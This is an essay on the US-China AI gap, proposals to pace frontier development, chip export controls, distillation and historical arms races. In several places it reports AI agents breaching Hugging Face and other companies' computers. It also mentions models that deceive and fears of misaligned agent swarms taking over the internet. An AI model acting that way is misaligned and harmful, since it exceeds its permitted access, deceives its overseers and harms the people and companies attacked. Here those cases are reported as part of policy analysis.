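Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to a figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, meaning that the best Chinese models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did that long ago.

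Epoch dates models by their public release, which can understate the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead. At half speed and with no dependence, a lead of seven months would last 14 months and a lead of nine would last 18. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

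Computing power provides another way to estimate the gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another.

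ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists who save effort by riding behind others, because Chinese laboratories also gain from following in other ways. They can buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, read about methods that American firms have already tried, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

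Those months show how much closer drafting has brought China, but they do not measure *d*. Nobody has observed how much Chinese progress would slow if American progress did. The months still suggest a rough limit. If Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind on their own and could still advance at full speed, they would overtake the United States once it had given up about 13 months of progress. The formula gives the same limit for a lead of 6.5 months and a *d* of one half.

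The evidence for this is thin. IFP had few experiments from which to estimate the value of distillation, and some of the missing months may reflect Chinese skill. Brookings describes how Chinese companies have turned to better algorithms and engineering to make up for a shortage of chips and capital. If that explains most of their progress, *d* is low and an American slowdown would soon use up the lead. ChinaTalk doubts it, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also help American firms.

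The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) cites a finding by the measurement firm Larridin that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the most complex tasks, which may include those that matter most for building the next generation of AI.

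The gap between the United States and China is easy to confuse with the gap between closed and open models. A developer of an *open* model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. A *closed* model runs only on computers its developer controls. Most Chinese companies publish their best models and the leading American companies do not, so the two gaps are often about the same size. The gaps would differ in size if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model secret or an American one published a model as good as the best closed ones.

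The national gap matters more to a government worried about a rival army, but the gap between open and closed models matters more to one worried about criminals, because it determines how soon people anywhere can run a dangerous model without its developer's safeguards. An American slowdown might also delay the arrival of dangerous open models, to the extent that they draw on American work.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

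On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, with automated AI research as the main concern. They wanted the ability to slow down later, and left open when anyone should use it.

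Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a group of agents as misaligned as the ones behind the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

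Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behavior. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time making them safe.

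His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts what rival firms may agree among themselves.
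3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

The lead matters in the second step. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only within the lead American companies hold over China, because if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would move ahead and endanger national security. Gaining one year from a six-month lead requires half of China's progress to depend on America's, and gaining two years requires three quarters. If the limit is roughly 13 months, the United States could gain the first of Amodei's two years alone but would need a longer lead or China's cooperation for the second.

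Amodei proposes that the United States and its allies lengthen their lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, stopping smuggling, and closing off remote access to data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against the theft of models and action against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, though this does not make the argument wrong. Timing is a bigger problem, because Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years but fears a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months.

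The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the plan asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It compares the plan to "Subversion" in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The column argues that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

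The model's formulas support the column on this point, but they also partly support Amodei. Suppose chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning, when both sides make the same choice, from 88% to 95%. The laggard then races unless it thinks losing control is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 3.6, so it is slightly more inclined to race. But a leader that pauses alone now has an 81% chance of winning, up from 62%. A longer lead therefore reduces what the leader loses by pausing alone, but it doesn't give the rival a reason to pause.

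How much a country should give up to stay ahead depends on what it would lose by falling behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A government less worried about China leading by a few months could keep its slowdown going after China caught up.

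Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. By the formula, a five-year delay from a six-month lead would require 90% of Chinese progress to depend on American progress. The two men disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. The United States could do most of the work alone if that takes a year,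 but will almost certainly need an agreement with China if it takes five.

Even so, the AI Futures Project supports starting with American rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic pacing would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

ChinaTalk draws a similar conclusion about delaying releases. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh material. The true gap might stay the same or grow, even if the Chinese models seemed to the public to be catching up. The delay would not count as pacing, because it would not slow the work inside American laboratories.

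### Export controls as a way to gain time

Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lead by limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for training and experiments. Anthropic says American controls have protected the democracies' large advantage in compute, but concedes that Chinese models are not far behind. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

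Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. IFP's 16-fold advantage is four doublings, worth about 13 months in total, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving China's compute would add about three months to the American lead, before counting anything China gains by drafting. If the United States halved its own compute, it would lose about three months. ChinaTalk uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

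Until November 2026 the controls had a large gap. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if they know the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to computing power for companies from Macau and from other countries on an American restricted list, including Russia and Iran.

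The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips would reach it at maximum output, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its work among them. The rule can also cover chips installed long ago if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

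A US rule now also requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. The US government thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the US had never enforced.

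How much time the new rule gains will depend on enforcement. Exporters must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and the US government will consider licence applications case by case. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule should hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. But it also reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure over claims that it had ignored smuggling.

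Distillation is harder to stop, because American companies want customers to use their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by 90% to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around them, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Anthropic's models. When a model writes software, customers can still see the code and the steps the model takes, which are useful training material even without the full reasoning.

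Blocking distillation would widen the United States' lead but would not necessarily let it forgo more progress. With a lead of 6.5 months and half of China's progress dependent on America's (*d* = 0.5), the United States can forgo at most 13 months of progress. If it ended all copying, the lead might grow to 13 months, but *d* would fall to zero, so the limit would still be 13 months. The United States would be further ahead in the meantime, which may matter to its military planners. Chip controls can raise the limit because they also slow the work Chinese laboratories do on their own.

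Export controls may also push China to make its own chips. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of China's market for AI chips before the controls of 2022 and nearly 50% three years later. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to chips made by Huawei. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to work harder towards a fully self-reliant supply chain.

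Chinese suppliers' larger market share is weak evidence that the controls have failed. Domestic suppliers gain share when foreign ones leave, even if the country has fewer chips overall, and China still has far less compute than the United States. The objection is stronger over a longer period. Once Chinese factories can supply the whole market, Washington will have lost both its influence over Chinese compute and a concession it could have offered in negotiations.

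The controls may also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. A 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, on an American memo about distillation, argues that Washington's policy on access to frontier AI serves America's own interests as well as openness. Trump's government issued the November rule on the day he left for China to meet President Xi Jinping. In an assurance game, each state paces only if it expects the other to, and Chinese officials could easily see the controls as preparation for a sprint. IFP would answer that a longer lead gives Washington more leverage. Both effects are plausible, and they work against each other.

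### Whether anyone can choose to stop

Some critics deny that competition forces anyone to keep developing AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, argues that the race is a choice. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei agreed to pause, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. All four run leading AI companies and have warned that AI could be disastrous. In reply to the objection that China's leader would also have to agree, AI Impacts suggests that the CEOs could contact him.

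The companies did pause some training in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which started on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

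The American government sometimes put other concerns ahead of speed. Anthropic had to completely suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. The government imposed both delays without a promise of restraint from China, although they affected the use of finished models more than work on new ones.

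These cases show that a competitor can slow down alone, but they are weaker evidence about whether a country could do so for long. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had broken into other companies' computers, when continuing as before might have exposed it to more breaches and lawsuits. It was protecting itself, which is easier than giving up an advantage for everyone's benefit. The August pause also lasted only two weeks. If the whole American industry had stopped for that long, it would have lost at most half a month of its six- or seven-month lead.

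When one American company pauses, the country may lose none of its lead, because other companies keep working and the national lead depends on whichever is furthest ahead. If the government slowed all of them, the lead would start to shrink at once unless China slowed by just as much, and officials would have to decide when to speed up again without knowing exactly how close China was.

Countries can choose to race and still find it hard to stop, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio's argument is most persuasive if leaders have misjudged their situation, for instance by underestimating how much they would lose in a catastrophe or how willing the other side is to stop. A leader who corrected such a mistake might find that pacing was in the country's interest.

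Lifland would use part of the lead to test how willing China is to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. With a lead of 6.5 months, stopping completely for three months of talks would use up nearly half the lead if Chinese progress were independent of American work, and about a quarter if half of that progress depended on it.

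## Competitive anxiety: when fear of the rival drives the race

If Washington stopped work on AI for three months of talks, as Lifland suggests, it would find out whether Beijing was willing to slow down. But if Beijing refused, Washington would not know why. Beijing might want to dominate the United States, fear that the United States would dominate China, or see less danger in AI. Each reason calls for a different response, and Chinese officials have the same problem in judging Washington.

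### Fear, ambition and a low estimate of the danger

*Competitive anxiety* is a government's fear that its own restraint will let a rival gain a lead it cannot recover. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. A government with this fear would prefer that nobody raced, whereas an ambitious government wants to lead and would keep racing even if it knew its rival was not. In the payoffs of the earlier games, a frightened government is in an assurance game because it values racing alone at 2 and shared restraint at 3, while an ambitious one is in a prisoner's dilemma because it values racing alone at 4.

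Fear can also be accurate. A threat estimate is a judgement about what a rival can do and intends to do, and evidence can show it to be right or wrong. Anxiety also depends on how much a government dreads the outcome, and a government may dread an unlikely outcome so much that it acts as if it were likely. One sign of this is a programme that continues after the evidence used to justify it has been discredited, although a government may also continue such a programme out of ambition.

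| Why a state keeps going | If it learned that its rival was pacing | If it learned that AI was more dangerous than it had thought |
|---|---|---|
| It fears falling behind | Slows down | Slows down if the danger outweighs the cost of falling behind |
| It wants to dominate | Keeps going | Slows down if the danger outweighs the prize |
| It sees little danger | Keeps going | Slows down |

Real governments contain people with all of these motives, and one official may have several of them.

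### The security dilemma

Political scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, the *security dilemma*, since the early Cold War. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the best-known account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state may build up its army to deter an attack, with no plans for conquest. Its neighbour sees the army but not the intention behind it, and builds up its own. The first state then takes the neighbour's soldiers as proof that it was right to worry.

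Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Some analysts also expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by finding an enemy's hidden submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports this worry along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

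A frightened rival and an ambitious one are hard to tell apart because they do many of the same things. An ambitious state has good reason to say that it is only protecting itself, and a frightened one may boast to avoid looking weak. Either state's leaders or intentions might also change. In an earlier book, Jervis described how much harm a mistake can do. Threats that might restrain an ambitious state will alarm a frightened one, and concessions that might calm a frightened state may encourage an ambitious one.

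The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models produced this kind of misunderstanding in June 2026. The US government, citing national security, had demanded only that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China's main English-language state newspaper, described the demand as an echo of Cold War tactics and a sign of Washington's tightening grip on the technology. Washington could say that it was keeping a dangerous tool from its enemies, but Wang and Zhang saw an attempt to preserve an American advantage.

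### How much confidence a frightened state needs

In the assurance game, a state that paces while its rival races gets 0. Suppose that being left behind costs it a further *x*, so that its payoff is −*x*, and let *p* again be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing now pays 3*p* − *x*(1 − *p*) on average. Racing still pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pacing is better when

*p* > (1 + *x*) / (2 + *x*)

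| Extra cost of being left behind, *x* | Confidence needed before the state paces |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 18 | 95% |

Two governments with the same intelligence about a rival can therefore make opposite choices. If both think China is 70% likely to keep to an agreed pace, the one with *x* = 1 will keep to it too, while the one with *x* = 4 will race.

Fear also makes a small suspicion more damaging. If a state assigns probability *q* to its rival being ambitious and certain to race, then *p* cannot exceed 1 − *q*. Pacing is possible only when *q* is below 1 / (2 + *x*). The state can tolerate suspicion of up to 50% at *x* = 0, but only 17% at *x* = 4.

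A single ambiguous event can carry a state over that limit. Suppose that Washington, with *x* = 4, thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing is ambitious, and expects it to pace otherwise. Washington therefore paces, until Beijing announces an enormous data centre. Washington believes that an ambitious government would certainly build one and that any other government would do so half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the chance that Beijing is ambitious to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. Washington starts to race, although Beijing is still probably harmless. If Beijing is frightened too, Washington's racing gives it much stronger grounds for suspicion than the data centre gave Washington.

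The calculation depends on how much more likely one kind of government is to build the data centre than the other. If every government would build it, the announcement would leave the suspicion at 10%.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, largely from fear of Germany. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Several scientists who joined the project were refugees from Hitler who believed they were racing him. The race was less close than they thought, because by mid-1942 German officials had decided against the huge industrial effort a bomb would have required.

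In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. Alsos supplied it in the spring of 1945, when it captured Germany's unfinished experimental reactor and several of its leading physicists.

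The American project did not slow down, and its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually counted as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience.

The project began out of fear of Germany, but that fear cannot explain why it continued. The United States was still fighting Japan, and in May 1943 the project's military committee had already discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. Rotblat recalled four decades later that Groves had said in 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The project also had momentum, since its most expensive factories were finished or nearly finished by the end of 1944. Secrecy kept the news about Germany from many of the people who might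 have acted on it.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If Congress set up such a programme out of fear of China, evidence that China was far behind might come too late to stop it.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, a lead in intercontinental missiles, known as the "missile gap." Khrushchev's boasts and Sputnik encouraged this belief. Declassified American intelligence estimates show that it was far from true.

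| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 in the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

Analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would want to produce them. Satellite photographs later revealed the mistake. Before then, the Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the missile gap. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights that he did not want to disclose.

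Khrushchev illustrates Jervis's point about boasting. He exaggerated his missile strength because he had few missiles and knew that the Americans could hit his country with bombers. Washington mistook his weakness for ambition and armed faster.

As with the bomb, the effort continued after better information undercut the fear that had seemed to justify it. The United States kept building until it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar, argued in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that pressure from the Air Force and Congress strongly influenced the number. The buildup gave the Soviet Union real reason for fear. Historians usually count Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles among the reasons Khrushchev sent shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962.

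These cases support the idea that fear can start a race and that the fear may rest on a wrong estimate. They also show that competitive anxiety is an incomplete explanation, because other interests grow around a programme once a government has built it, and removing the fear may no longer be enough to end the race.

### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China, and the US and Chinese governments both responded within two days. Trump replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Mint reports that, in a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax" and suggested that China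 might be among those who benefited from such warnings.

Trump's words show more ambition than fear. He wants to stay ahead of a rival he believes is already behind, and he does not think going faster puts the country at risk. Given those beliefs, the danger from a single racer in the earlier games is near zero and the prize is enormous, which makes a prisoner's dilemma likely. Assurances from Beijing would do little to change his mind, but evidence of danger might.

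Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, came much closer to expressing competitive anxiety. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports his warning that nothing else will matter if Beijing takes the lead. Taken literally, this makes *x* so large that only near certainty about Chinese restraint could justify pacing. Amodei wants to slow down, but he called the chance that China would not do the same the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

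The hope of winning everything and the fear of losing everything both depend on the belief that AI will have one winner. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, traces this belief to Silicon Valley. In *Chinese and US experts agree*, Chen and Chen quote him as saying that American officials expect one country to "squash" the others, as a company does its competitors, and that these officials may be wrong. If several countries can prosper with advanced AI, *x* is smaller and a government needs less confidence in its rival.

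According to Mint, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls for a slowdown and about the claim that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve no one's interest (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). His answer fits the claim about a Chinese lead at least as well as the calls for a slowdown, so it is weak evidence that Beijing rejects any slowdown.

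It is also weak evidence that Beijing thinks AI is safe. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang had warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. China's internet regulator has since updated its safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond human control.

The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, was much harsher. It called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and described its ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, its action against distillation, and its protection of model weights from theft as an agenda against China. It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate afterwards. This is partly fair about the order of events, because he does want to widen the American lead while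 the democracies slow down. The editorial shows fear of containment, or at least an attempt to arouse it. It claims that shutting China out would make a loss of control more likely, so it does not deny the danger of AI.

An editorial in a state tabloid may reveal little about what Chinese engineers believe. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to do his job as well as he does within a year. Liu keeps working on AI because he believes other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The same fear drove the refugees who worked on the Manhattan Project, though Liu's is directed at an American company. Readers in China's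 technology community overwhelmingly supported him. His post is not government policy, but it is a better example of competitive anxiety than anything Guo said.

Zhang also describes how hard it is for one side to read the other's motives. At a conference in Seoul in 2026, a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years could hardly believe that Amodei supported export controls simply because he preferred democracies to lead. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot. For instance, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributes Anthropic's position to worry about cheaper competitors, and notes that its models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's. The commercial motive may well be real, but an analyst who sees no other motive will not expect Americans to keep a promise that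 costs them money.

### The Chinese advisers in Hong Kong

Chinese experts gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong, which *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) dates to 2 December 2026. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays on the speed of AI. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

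The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays their comments from the South China Morning Post. The comments mainly show a different view of the risk. Neither man argued that China had to keep going because America would. Gong described AI as an engineering system that people build and can therefore make safe, a view that supports regulating it but not delaying it. Like Amodei, both men have an interest in their argument, because their institutions benefit from fast development.

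The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and the Hong Kong panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with such systems. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set. If he is right, Gao's targeted restrictions would have to apply before anyone was sure a system was dangerous, which could mean slowing down.

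Chinese experts have never all agreed on this question. When Elon Musk and others called in 2023 for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

American fear of falling behind makes most sense if China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating on purpose.

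China's public behaviour supports him to some extent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. China puts more visible effort into getting people to use AI. A speaker quoted in *China's AI strategy hailed* (Yang, 2026) noted how actively the government was promoting AI to companies and government bodies. Beijing regards AI as a source of economic growth and national power, and a country can gain both from wide use without winning a race to superintelligence.

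Much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which benefit from subsidies and light regulation. This lobbying resembles the Air Force's missile estimates. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's policy paper on the competition, arguing that the company assumes powerful AI will arrive very soon and uses the resulting emergency for its own purposes. If powerful AI is more than a decade away, chip controls bring less benefit and give China more time to build an independent industry.

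There are several reasons to be cautious about Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion. A government that was racing in secret would also say little about it in public. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its emphasis on using AI may reflect this shortage more than its goals. Some Chinese companies are open about larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has announced plans for superintelligence, and leading figures from Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu and Kimi attended the AGI-Next Frontier Summit, according to The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents*. However, that article is mostly about agents that can finish long tasks, and such agents are useful to ordinary businesses too.

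The threat could also come true because Americans believe in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may not be racing now but might feel compelled to if the idea takes hold. It also notes that Washington has loosened some chip controls, allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

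On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants strong AI and wide use of it, but has no crash programme for superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring to Washington, because China may not be pacing its development either, and its companies have stayed within about seven months of the American frontier. If the United States stopped, they might take the lead even without aiming for superintelligence.

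### How dangerous experts think the race is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

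The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts see a 16.6% chance (uncertainty range 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe by late 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. If governments and companies take practical and cost-effective measures, that chance falls to about 7%, while the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities remains at 12%.

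The fall may be good news for attempts to control the race, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The category combines companies with states and does not show whether fear or ambition drives them. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. The experts may have regarded racing as a cause of other harms, since they often commented that race pressure makes the most severe risks worse.

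### Why winning could be dangerous

A government that fears losing usually assumes that winning would make it safe. Katzke and Futerman deny this in *The Manhattan Trap*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* develops many of the same points. Their combined case runs roughly as follows:

1. **A state races because it expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage.** Otherwise coming second would not be a disaster. Some analysts doubt the advantage would last, because rivals could steal the technology.
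2. **A rival that expects the same has a reason to attack first.** It might sabotage data centres, or a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories might turn into a war. But both powers have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close.
3. **Racing makes it harder to keep control of the system.** Competitors have less time for safety work and less reason to share what they learn. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI that seeks power would emerge by 2043.
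4. **A safe victory could still destroy the winner's political system.** Whoever controlled the technology could use it against people at home as well as abroad.
5. **The race therefore threatens the security that it is meant to protect, and each side would do better if neither raced.**

The argument is most convincing against a state racing for total dominance, because a state that believes AI could bring such dominance also has reason to think the race is dangerous. It is much less convincing against a state that wants better software, a stronger economy or a modest military advantage. Such a state need not hold that belief, and these goals can justify most of what American and Chinese companies build today.

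The main reply is that losing the race could be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He said it could then use part of its lead to work on safety and supervise an international safety system from a position of strength. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that America must act faster and more decisively to extend its lead, and that access to advanced chips was the main way China's Communist Party could catch up.

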